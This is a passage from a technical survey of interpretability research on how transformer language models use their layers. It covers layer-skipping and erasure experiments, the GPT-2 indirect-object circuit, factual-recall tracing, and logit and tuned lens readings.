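The same researchers also tested how deep in the model the information at each token remains necessary, using a method they call residual erasure. They replaced one token's residual stream at one depth with an average stream and left all the other tokens unchanged. They computed the average over many tokens of GSM8K text at the same depth, so it contained nothing specific to the problem. They then measured the largest change in the probabilities at the answer tokens.

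Erasure removes much more than skipping a layer does, because it deletes the embedding and everything the earlier layers wrote at that token. If erasing a question token's stream at layer 50 has no effect, the layers after 50 need nothing further from that token. The answer can still depend on the token, because attention may already have moved its information to other tokens.

When Llama 3.1 8B was given a basic arithmetic question, all the tokens were about equally important until the middle of the model, and erasing them in the second half made little difference. This pattern shows no sign of step-by-step calculation, in which a model might solve "2 + 3 + 4" by adding 2 and 3 in its early layers and then adding 4 to the result in later ones. In that case, one might expect the token "4" to remain important to a greater depth than "2" or "3".

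The researchers also tried a two-hop question, in which the model has to find one fact before it can look up another. For instance, to name the capital of the country where a person was born, it first has to identify the country. The results were less clear than for arithmetic, but the second half again had little effect. Integrated gradients, a method that estimates influence from how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, gave similar results for both questions.

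Llama 3.1 70B behaved the same way. The Qwen 3 models needed the question tokens to a greater depth, but that depth did not increase for later steps of a calculation.

Csordás and colleagues take the lack of delay as evidence that the models don't compose intermediate results, that is, solve one part of a problem and use the result in the next. Erasure alone doesn't establish this. Attention could copy the "4" to the final token early on, and the copy could stay in the residual stream until the model has added 2 and 3. Erasing the original "4" after it was copied would then have no effect, even though the model did the steps in order. The test finds the last layer at which other tokens need information from the erased token, which may be well before the model uses that information.

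The skipping experiments make it less likely that layers in the second half add numbers in sequence at the final token. If they did, skipping one layer should change what the next ones write, and those changes were small. The first half could still work in a sequence of steps, since layers there do depend on one another.

A training experiment supports the idea that late layers are used for the current prediction. Language models are normally trained to predict every token of a question, even though much of the question is unpredictable. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters on arithmetic problems, and trained some of them to predict only the answers. If late layers at the question tokens normally help predict the question, these models could use them to prepare the answer instead. Residual erasure suggests that they did, because information at the question tokens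 mattered until a later layer than in the models that also predicted the questions.

MoEUT, a design that passes the text through the same group of layers repeatedly, used more of its depth than a standard transformer even when it was trained to predict the questions as well as the answers. On problems longer than those in training, it scored 36% with this training and 63% when trained only on the answers. The standard transformer's score rose less, from 41% to 48%.

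Unlike the general-purpose Llama models, all the models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, so the standard design doesn't make a lack of composition unavoidable. This comparison is only exploratory, because the researchers judged depth by eye on four problems and trained only one model of each kind. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic did not clearly change how it used its late layers, even when the training scored only the answers.

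### Hiding all but the most recent layers

The experiments above remove one layer or one token at a time. Another approach hides every write made more than a certain number of layers earlier, which directly tests whether late layers lose access to early writes as the residual stream grows.

An experiment on GPT-2 XL let each sublayer read only the outputs of the last $k$ layers. It replaced each older output with its average at that token position, which preserves any constant part that later layers depend on. The effective layer horizon is the smallest $k$ at which the model still behaves essentially as normal.

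With the shortest horizons, the model's loss was nearly 9, not far below the 10.8 it would get by assigning equal probability to all 50,257 tokens. As $k$ increased, the loss fell smoothly towards its normal value of 3.14, most steeply between $k=10$ and $k=25$. The smallest GPT-2 model, tested the same way, seemed too small to have a clear horizon.

GPT-2 XL evidently relies on some writes that are more than 10 layers old, since the loss falls so much once they become available. A write's share of the stream shrinks by a factor of about 1.6 over 10 layers and 3 over 25 as the stream grows at its usual rate, but this dilution evidently doesn't make a write useless after 10 layers.

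A short horizon would imply that circuits from the input to the output are long. If each layer could use only the previous 10, information from the embedding would need at least four intermediate writes to reach the end of a 48-layer model, for example at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. With a horizon of 1, every circuit would have to run through every layer. A short horizon would count against the idea that a deep network behaves like a collection of shallow ones. But a long path might involve only a few steps of computation, because some of the intermediate layers might only copy information forward.

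The shape of the loss curve is hard to interpret because changing $k$ also changes how many layers the restriction affects. For example, a horizon of 10 doesn't restrict layer 5, which has fewer than 10 layers before it. The table shows this effect in a 48-layer model, which has 1,128 links if each pair of an earlier and a later layer counts as one.

| Horizon $k$ | Layers that lose access to something | Share of links hidden |
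|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 96% |
| 10 | 37 | 62% |
| 25 | 22 | 22% |
| 40 | 7 | 2% |

Between $k=10$ and $k=25$, the share of hidden links falls from 62% to 22%. The loss would fall steeply over that range even if a write from 40 layers earlier were as useful as one from the previous layer. The curve therefore doesn't establish that importance declines with distance.

One remedy is to restrict only the layers from 20 onward and test horizons of up to 20, so that every horizon affects the same layers. That would make the comparison fair but give no information about the horizons of the first 20 layers.

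This remedy would also help compare GPT-2 XL with Llama. If Llama's second-half layers make little use of one another's outputs, layer 70 must rely on writes from the first 40 layers, at least 30 layers back. Hiding writes from more than 25 layers back should then seriously harm performance. It would do much less harm in a model whose late layers build mainly on recent ones. The existing GPT-2 XL curve can't distinguish these two arrangements because it combines the losses from restricting layers at all depths.

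### Weaknesses in the evidence

Ten maths problems are a small sample, and adding more text can only raise a maximum. If a circuit linking two late layers operated once in every 10,000 tokens, a sample of 2,000 tokens would have an 82% chance of missing it. The low scores of late layers are convincing for the problems that Csordás and colleagues tested, because even the largest change was small, but they can't rule out rare circuits.

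The evidence that early and late layers matter about equally to the current prediction is weaker because it uses each layer's maximum effect across tokens. A layer can score high by completely changing the prediction at a single token, so one that changes the prediction at half of all tokens could score the same as one that changes it at one in a thousand. Averaging over many tokens can give a different ranking. In Garcia's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, which used averages, deleting layers near the start did far more harm than deleting late ones. Late layers clearly matter to the current prediction, but on a typical token they may matter much less than the earliest layers.

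Dividing by the size of the original write also means that high scores can come from tokens where the later layer writes very little. If a later layer normally writes a vector of norm 10 and skipping the earlier layer changes it by 1, the score is 0.1. If the later layer writes a vector of norm only 0.5 at another token and skipping changes it by 0.4, the score there is 0.8, and the maximum over tokens is therefore 0.8.

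The attempt to train Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic shows that a maximum can be misleading. After training, the map of maximum effects on future tokens seemed to show much deeper computation, but in individual problems most of the change was confined to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

Skipping, like deletion, gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, so a large change in what a later layer writes may be a malfunction. This casts more doubt on the high scores of early layers than on the low scores of late ones, since a layer that hardly responds to an unfamiliar input isn't malfunctioning much. Massive activations could also produce large effects at later tokens, but they usually come from a single layer, so they can't explain the high scores throughout the first half of the model.

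Effects measured one layer at a time also don't show what a group of layers does together. *Accordion* (2026) reports an example from a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing what each layer wrote on its second pass, one layer at a time, caused increases in loss that summed to 0.053, but removing all the second-pass writes together increased the loss by only 0.013. The paper does not determine the cause. Each single removal may disturb the remaining second passes, causing damage that partly disappears when those passes are removed too. The reverse could be true of Llama's late layers, where each layer might matter little to the next while all of them together matter a great deal. Skipping one layer at a time would not reveal this.

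### Results on other models and tasks

Csordás and colleagues found the same contrast between halves in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and a weaker one in the Qwen 3 models. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, all layers had somewhat larger effects on later predictions, but the two halves still differed sharply. Csordás and colleagues later extended the study to OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and again reported that skipping second-half layers had much weaker effects.

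In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) found similarly weak late-layer effects in most of the seven families of protein models they studied. ESM3 was a partial exception because its weakest effects came mainly from early layers.

Most of these tests use short, self-contained inputs, but *Do Agents Think Deeper?* skipped layers while models worked as agents, planning over many turns and using tools for research, programming and table analysis. Layer importance varied with depth differently than it did on single-turn tasks, so the maps from ten maths problems may not describe how the same layers behave during longer tasks.

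## Circuits worked out in detail, and what their early and late parts do

Researchers have traced how transformer language models perform a handful of tasks to individual attention heads, MLPs or neurons. These studies describe what information the early parts of a circuit pass on and how the late parts use it.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average,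 which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

The circuit has 26 heads. It detects which name occurs twice, steers attention away from that name and copies the other one. In the usual notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Layers and heads are both numbered from 0, so the last layer is layer 11.

The detection takes place in layers 0 to 6. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 attend to the first "John" and write information about its position. Induction heads in layers 5 and 6 provide similar information, with the help of previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4. The induction heads attend to the token after the first "John", as in the Harry Potter example, but here later heads mainly use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

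In layers 7 and 8, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last token, "to". Three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Eight backup heads in layers 9 to 11 take over much of the copying if the name movers are removed.

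Wang and colleagues also worked out what the S-inhibition heads transmit. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position of the repeated name, its identity or both had changed. The results fit a simple sum, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. $t$ is 1 if the identity information is correct, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name and −1 if it comes from the other name in the sentence. Position counts for more than twice as much as identity. The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads, since altering it there had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads.

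### Direct and total effects in this circuit

Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect by replacing what it sends to the output with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names. They froze all the other heads but let later MLPs respond, so their definition of a direct effect is slightly broader than the one given at the start. Only five heads had a large direct effect. Name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the logit difference, and the two negative name movers lowered it.

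The table compares this with the effect of removing whole groups of heads from the circuit. Removing a head here means replacing its output with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names.

| Heads removed | Layers | Direct effect | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.62 |
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | None | 0.60 |
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | None | 1.31 |
| Induction | 5, 6 | None | 0.97 |
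| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | Small | 0.24 |
| Name movers | 9, 10 | Large, positive | 2.11 |
| Name movers and six backup heads | 9–11 | Positive | 0.81 |
| Negative name movers | 10, 11 | Large, negative | 4.07 |

The intact circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 in this test and 3.10 in the paper's main test, so these figures are best compared with one another.

The heads that act most strongly on the output are among those whose removal does the least damage. In the full model, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over and the negative heads stopped opposing them. The S-inhibition heads hardly affect the output directly, yet removing them eliminates almost all of the logit difference. As in the earlier example with three writes, the losses from removing each group don't add up to the total logit difference. For the five groups that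 help with the task, they sum to 7.9, three times the total, because each step depends on the ones before it.

The heads in layers 0 to 6 act at the second "John" or earlier, so they affect the prediction only through later tokens. From layer 7 on, the circuit's heads act at the last token. This division resembles the one Csordás and colleagues found between the two halves of Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama's late layers seem to work largely independently of one another, while in GPT-2 small the name movers depend on S-inhibition heads one to three layers earlier, and the negative name movers respond to the name movers.

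The circuit contains no MLPs, because Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention. Removing the first layer's MLP reversed the model's preference between the names. Removing any other single MLP did little, but removing all the others together also reversed the preference, leaving a logit difference of −1.1. The table therefore omits much of what the task requires, both early and late.

### How later work revised the circuit

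Wang and colleagues already knew their circuit was incomplete. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model, then compared the two. For most sets of heads the two stayed close, but a search for bad cases found sets that left their logit differences 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the model about as well as the full circuit, so matching the model's performance is weak evidence that a circuit is the right one.

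How well a circuit matches the model also depends on how one measures the match. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that small changes in the ablation method alter a circuit's score considerably. Haklay and colleagues found that circuits for this task in Llama-3-8B matched the model better if they specified the tokens at which each component matters.

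Other researchers have divided the heads into smaller parts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced the task through sparse features, which are directions in the activations that each respond to a fairly specific property of the text. The feature circuits agreed closely with the heads, but they differed somewhat between sentences that begin with "Mary and John" and those that begin with "John and Mary", which the original analysis had treated alike. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposed the weights and named some of the signals that S-inhibition head 8.6 sends to negative head 11.10. It also found many components that respond to the token after a name, only a few of which matter, and could not fully explain their role.

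The largest revision concerns other models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected groups of heads by their attention patterns and removed one group at a time in three models, including the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. Each model uses about 1 billion parameters per token. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Previous-token | Induction | S-inhibition | Name movers |
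|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | +1 | −18 |

Early heads matter most in Pythia, and later heads matter most in the other two models. Pythia's late heads still matter, however. Removing its name movers and S-inhibition heads together cut accuracy to 37.6% and made the wrong name more likely than the right one, even though removing the name movers alone had improved performance. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, so how important they appear depends on the metric.

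Removing a group of early heads can damage a model generally, and Xu notes that random comparison groups in the first two layers give very variable results. In OLMo, removing random heads from the same layers as the name movers caused a loss of almost 10 points, so the 17-point loss from removing the name movers is not very specific to them. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% accuracy, so Xu's figure for GPT-2 probably reflects a problem with Xu's test. The three larger models preferred the right name almost every time.

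### Assembling words from fragments

When a word spans several tokens, the model has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the core of this process in layer 1 of Llama2-7B, the second of its 32 layers (counting from 0).

They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They then measured the cosine similarity at layer 30 between the residual stream at the last fragment and the residual stream for the unsplit word. A high value means that the model has reconstructed the word. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token was also the same as for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

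The experiment uses pairs of splits that share one fragment. The model reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or" (0.91) but fails to reconstruct "error" from "err" and "or" (0.48). Since the last fragments are identical, the difference must come from the first fragment, and only attention can carry information from there to the last one. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of layer 1's attention at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one and let the model continue. Over about 6,400 pairs, this closed 53% of the gap, raising average similarity to the successful word from 0.43 to about 0.71, compared with 0.95 in the successful run. Copying the output of an earlier component had no effect.

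In other pairs, the two words share their first fragment. For example, "folder" and "food" both begin with "fo", but the model reconstructs "folder" well from its fragments and "food" poorly. For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Evidently, attention carries information about the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the last one. As a check, the researchers tried the attention copy on ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is no word to assemble. Copying attention closed about 6% of the gap for these phrases, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure.

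Longer words take more layers. For words with two fragments, 80% of the gap had closed by layer 2, and for words with six, the same share had closed by layer 6. The fragments between the first and last relay information from the first, each over a window of two or three layers.

Twelve models from eight families showed the same two steps, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in an absolute-position model first has to identify the preceding token, but they have not tested this.

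This circuit's position helps explain why deleting early layers does so much harm, because every later layer that uses the meaning of a split word depends on the circuit's output. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last fragment lowered similarity from 0.95 to 0.78, and the layer 0 MLP mattered about as much. Removing an MLP beyond layer 3 left similarity above 0.93. The study covers only words that also exist as single tokens, and rare names and technical terms, which tokenizers always split, may work differently.

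### Recalling facts

Much of the work on where models store facts goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced causal tracing. The method compares three runs. In the first, GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carries information the answer depends on.

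Restoring vectors helped most in the middle layers at the subject's last token and in the late layers at the prompt's last token. At the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. For these tests, the researchers restored about ten neighbouring layers at a time, so the result identifies a range of layers, not a single layer.

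Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) identified the steps between the two places in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, partly by blocking attention between chosen tokens. MLPs in the early and middle layers first add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at its last token. Information about the relation, such as location, then reaches the last token of the prompt. In later layers, attention heads at the last token extract the matching fact from the subject. The MLPs thus contribute largely through a future-token effect, as do the early heads of the indirect-object circuit.

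Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results gave essentially no help in choosing which MLP layer to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing found little effect, which would be unexpected if tracing showed where a fact is stored.

One possible explanation is that tracing and editing test different properties of a layer. Tracing restores information that the noise destroyed, so it finds layers that the original fact passes through. An edit only has to add something that later layers will use instead of the original fact, and it can do so in a layer that played no part in the original computation. Tracing is still evidence about how information flows, but it can't establish that a fact is stored only in a middle layer.

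### Multi-step recall and planning in attribution graphs

Head-by-head analysis becomes laborious in large models. Anthropic uses a more automatic method called an attribution graph, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained sparse features to replace the model's MLPs, then graphed how the features active on a single prompt affect one another and the output.

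One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas, which depended on those for Dallas and contributed to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The model evidently finds the state and then uses it to find the capital, within one pass through the layers. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the answer doesn't come only from the two-step route.

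This is evidence that models sometimes use one intermediate result to compute another. Csordás and colleagues had found no clear sign of such steps in the second half of Llama's layers. Both results can be right, because the steps may happen in earlier layers, and the studies used different models.

In another case, the model completed a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and the alternative "habit" were already active at the preceding line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to end the line with a different rhyme and change the words before it to fit. Measuring how these features affect the token right after the line break would capture little of their importance, because they mainly affect words several tokens later.

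The graphs have two limits as evidence about depth. First, they take the attention patterns from the real run as given and don't explain them. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so such a graph would leave out the step with the largest total effect. Second, each feature can write to the MLP outputs of many later layers. If the original model repeats a computation or builds it up gradually over several layers, the graph may show it as one feature, so counting the steps in the graph doesn't give the number of layers the model needed.

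The replacement also only approximates the original, and the graphs contain error terms for what it misses. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are mostly successes, so they are good evidence that a mechanism exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

### Late components that restrain the output

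The negative name movers first drew attention because they worked against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a better explanation for head 10.7 by examining it on ordinary web text instead of the name task. If earlier layers predict a token that already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit.

For instance, earlier layers might continue "All's fair in love and" with another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and suppresses the repetition, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the token that earlier layers would copy is correct, so suppressing it looks like a mistake.

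The head's weights support this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. Most of the head's effect on the loss is direct. The two negative heads also account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed, because they have less to suppress without a copied name.

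Other late components change how confident the model is. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, which sit in the last layer's MLP and have unusually large output weights. These neurons write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions are like this.

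An entropy neuron's write hardly changes any logit by itself, but it lengthens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales everything else down. Suppose two tokens have logits of 5 and 3, and an entropy neuron makes the stream 25% longer. The logits become 4 and 2.4, and the odds between the tokens fall from 7.4 to 5.0, so the model is less certain even though the order of the tokens stays the same.

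To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the effect on the loss, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it fixed. The two effects were about the same for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The usual calculation of direct effects treats the scale as a constant, so it would make these neurons look almost useless.

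The same study describes token frequency neurons, which adjust the logits to move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. Those frequencies are a sensible default when the text provides little information about the next token. Entropy neurons also lower the model's confidence in repeated passages, where induction heads tend to make it very confident. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

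### How concentrated circuits are in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Most detailed work on heads has studied models with standard attention, where each head has its own keys and values. Keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them. Many newer models use grouped query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped query attention. It counted how many heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage.

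| Model | Layers | Top head for names is in layer | Names | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that how concentrated circuits are depends more on the type of attention than on model size. In Pythia, the most important head is in the middle of the model or somewhat later. In Qwen, it is in the last layer of the smallest model and in the first layer of the two larger ones.

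However, the counts are not directly comparable, because removing one set of keys and values disables six heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, half of the layer, but only one in Pythia. In each Qwen model, the five top-ranked heads for the name task are in a single layer and numbered consecutively, as expected if they share one set of keys and values.

When removing part of the first layer hurts performance, the cause may also be general damage rather than the loss of a circuit. In both larger Qwen models, the same shared part of layer 0 ranks highest for names and for facts, two tasks that have little in common. Venkatesh's control for the name task removed a random head from a middle layer, so it can't show whether the first layer belongs to a circuit for names or is needed for every task. The induction test doesn't settle this, because it scored heads by their attention patterns and picked out heads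 in the middle and later layers.

Pythia also seems to have done poorly on the name task. The logit differences before any ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.55, or odds of at most 1.7 to 1. Using different sentences, Xu measured a difference of 4.00 in Pythia 1B, or odds of about 55 to 1. A circuit for a task the model barely performs may look very different from one for a task it does well.

The factual-recall results depend heavily on the prompts. Reducing Pythia-6.9B's accuracy by 80% took 93 head ablations on facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only four on the larger set of facts that Pythia-6.9B knew. Venkatesh also describes a sudden transition in factual recall between the two smaller Qwen models, but the number of ablations needed for the smallest is given as eight in the text and one in the table. Three models are also a small sample for identifying a transition. Qwen and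 Pythia differ in training data as well as attention, so attention alone may not explain the differences in their results. The study's best-supported result is that a model's first layer can be indispensable for very different tasks, which agrees with the deletion experiments.

### Whether early parts are general and late parts specific

A common generalisation is that early parts of circuits serve many tasks, while late parts are specific to one task and act directly on the output.

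There is good evidence that the early parts of circuits are general. Word assembly is useful for almost any text. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token heads of the indirect-object circuit attend to the previous token more strongly than any other heads in the model, even on random tokens, and two of the three duplicate-token heads also detect repetition in random tokens. In OLMoE, Xu found that previous-token heads were the most important group on three of four tasks (comparing years, continuing sequences and remembering which person lives in which city). But removing them raised accuracy by 26 points on the fourth task, which involved indirect objects, so a general component can interfere with a particular task.

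Some early heads are more specialised. Wang and colleagues found that head 0.10, in the first layer, attends to an earlier copy of the current token when that token is a name, but not when it is one of a series of random tokens.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that late parts are specific to one task. Head 10.7 suppresses copying across ordinary text, and entropy neurons adjust confidence whatever the subject. Most of the name movers and their backups also help to predict the next token even in repeated sequences of random tokens. These heads copy whatever they attend to, and earlier heads direct their attention. They look specific because they write a particular name.

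The claim that late parts act directly holds for the name movers and for most of what head 10.7 does. Entropy neurons are an exception because they work through the final normalisation. The name movers also have an indirect effect because they trigger the negative heads after them. The circuits are alike mainly in where their parts write. Early parts often write at tokens before the prediction and act through later attention, while late parts write at the current token and change its logits or the gaps between them.

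### How the choice of circuits affects the evidence

Researchers choose which circuits to study partly for convenience. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, calls the indirect-object task the most replicated in its field. It tested its six methods on GPT-2 small partly because that was the only model size at which they all ran comfortably. A task is convenient if the answer is one token, the wrong answer is equally clear, and thousands of sentences can share a template. Much of what language models do has none of these properties.

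Methods for finding circuits favour some parts over others. Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards, looking at each step for heads that affected the ones they had already found. Such a search starts from components with a strong direct effect, which are usually late. Automatic methods can miss earlier components. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that a common method gives the S-inhibition heads low scores and drops some of them when it has to return a small circuit, although the model fails at the task without them. McDougall and colleagues warn that searching only for helpful components will miss the negative heads.

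Comparing similar prompts misses some of what the early layers do. If two sentences differ only in their names, replacing activations from one with those from the other leaves intact anything the model does in the same way for both. For example, the first layers may recognise that the words form an ordinary sentence about giving, and the comparison would not reveal this even if every later step depended on it. Circuits found this way include only the early parts that distinguish the two prompts.

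The tasks may also produce the familiar order of early detection and late copying. When the answer is a word that appeared earlier in the text, one head has to find it before another can write it. Concentrated circuits are also easier to describe than diffuse ones. A circuit of 26 heads took a long paper to explain, and no one has published a comparable account of the 50 to 135 heads that Venkatesh had to remove to stop the Pythia models from recalling shared facts.

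## Readings of the prediction and the representation at each layer

Researchers have mapped detailed circuits for only a few tasks. For any text, they can get a coarser picture by recording the residual stream at each depth and testing what can be read from it, such as the likely next token or the meaning of a word. They can also compare the stream at different depths. These methods don't change the model's computation, so they give only indirect evidence of importance.

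### The logit lens in Llama 3.1 70B

The logit lens leaves out everything that later layers write. If $w_k$ is layer $k$'s write and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, the model's logits and the lens's logits at layer $l$ are

$$\text{logits} = \mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k \ge l} w_k\Big) W_U \qquad\qquad \text{lens}_l = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\, W_U$$

Apart from changes in the scale of Norm, the lens therefore adds up the direct effects of everything written so far. In the earlier example with three writes, it would show a logit of 0.2 after A, 1.2 after M and 2.0 after B. A would seem to supply a tenth of the final logit, though deleting A removes 60% of it.

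Csordás and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 3.1 70B on their maths problems and compared its predictions with the model's final prediction, using KL divergence and the overlap between the five most likely tokens. By both measures, the lens's predictions start to approach the final one around the middle of the model. The layers' relative contributions and their effects on later tokens also decline there, which supports the researchers' view that the second half of the model refines the current prediction.

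If the lens is accurate, most of the direct effect on the prediction comes from the second half of the layers. The first half can still have large total effects. For example, the lens would barely register the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, although the indirect-object circuit fails without them.

### Why the lens can misread early layers

An early layer may contain a good prediction in a form that the unembedding can't decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes two ways this can happen. Later layers may add nearly the same vector regardless of the text, which the logit lens omits. Different layers may also represent the same information along different directions, which the paper calls representational drift.

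The errors can be large. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the token it ranked first was often the one the model had just read.

The lens also systematically favours some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the lens's average token probabilities and the model's is 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token about a sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives it. The same divergence is only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ greatly in ability.

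The change halfway through Llama could therefore partly reflect a change of format. The first half might already represent much of the prediction, and the second half might rewrite it in directions that the unembedding reads. But the layer-skipping experiments found a boundary at about the same depth without using a lens, so a change of format can't be the whole explanation.

### What the tuned lens corrects

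The tuned lens adds a trained translator at each layer, made up of a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector stands in for what later layers add on average. The matrix is needed because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer, as the documentation page *Tuned Lens* explains. Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence from the model's own final prediction. Because the target is this prediction and not the true next token, training doesn't reward the translator for learning facts about text that the model hasn't learned.

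The correction substantially lowers both the bias and the perplexity of the intermediate predictions. The corrected predictions also tend to improve with each layer and converge smoothly on the final one. A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss, so the representation's format seems to change gradually.

However, the translator can compute part of the prediction itself. Suppose the stream after the first layer contains little more than the current token, "New". Its matrix can learn to turn "New" into "York", even if the model doesn't make that connection until layer 10. The tuned lens therefore estimates how well a linear step could predict the model's output from the stream. This is a fairer test than the logit lens of what information is present, but it doesn't establish that the model has already formed the prediction.

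### Early guesses and later revisions

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) proposed, based on tuned lens readings, that models guess first and refine later. They studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2 7B and Llama 3 8B on English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At each layer, they recorded the token that the lens ranked first and how common that token was in Wikipedia.

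At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. Those ten tokens make up about a quarter of the text and a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common ranked first for about 10% of passages in early layers and for roughly four times as many passages at the end.

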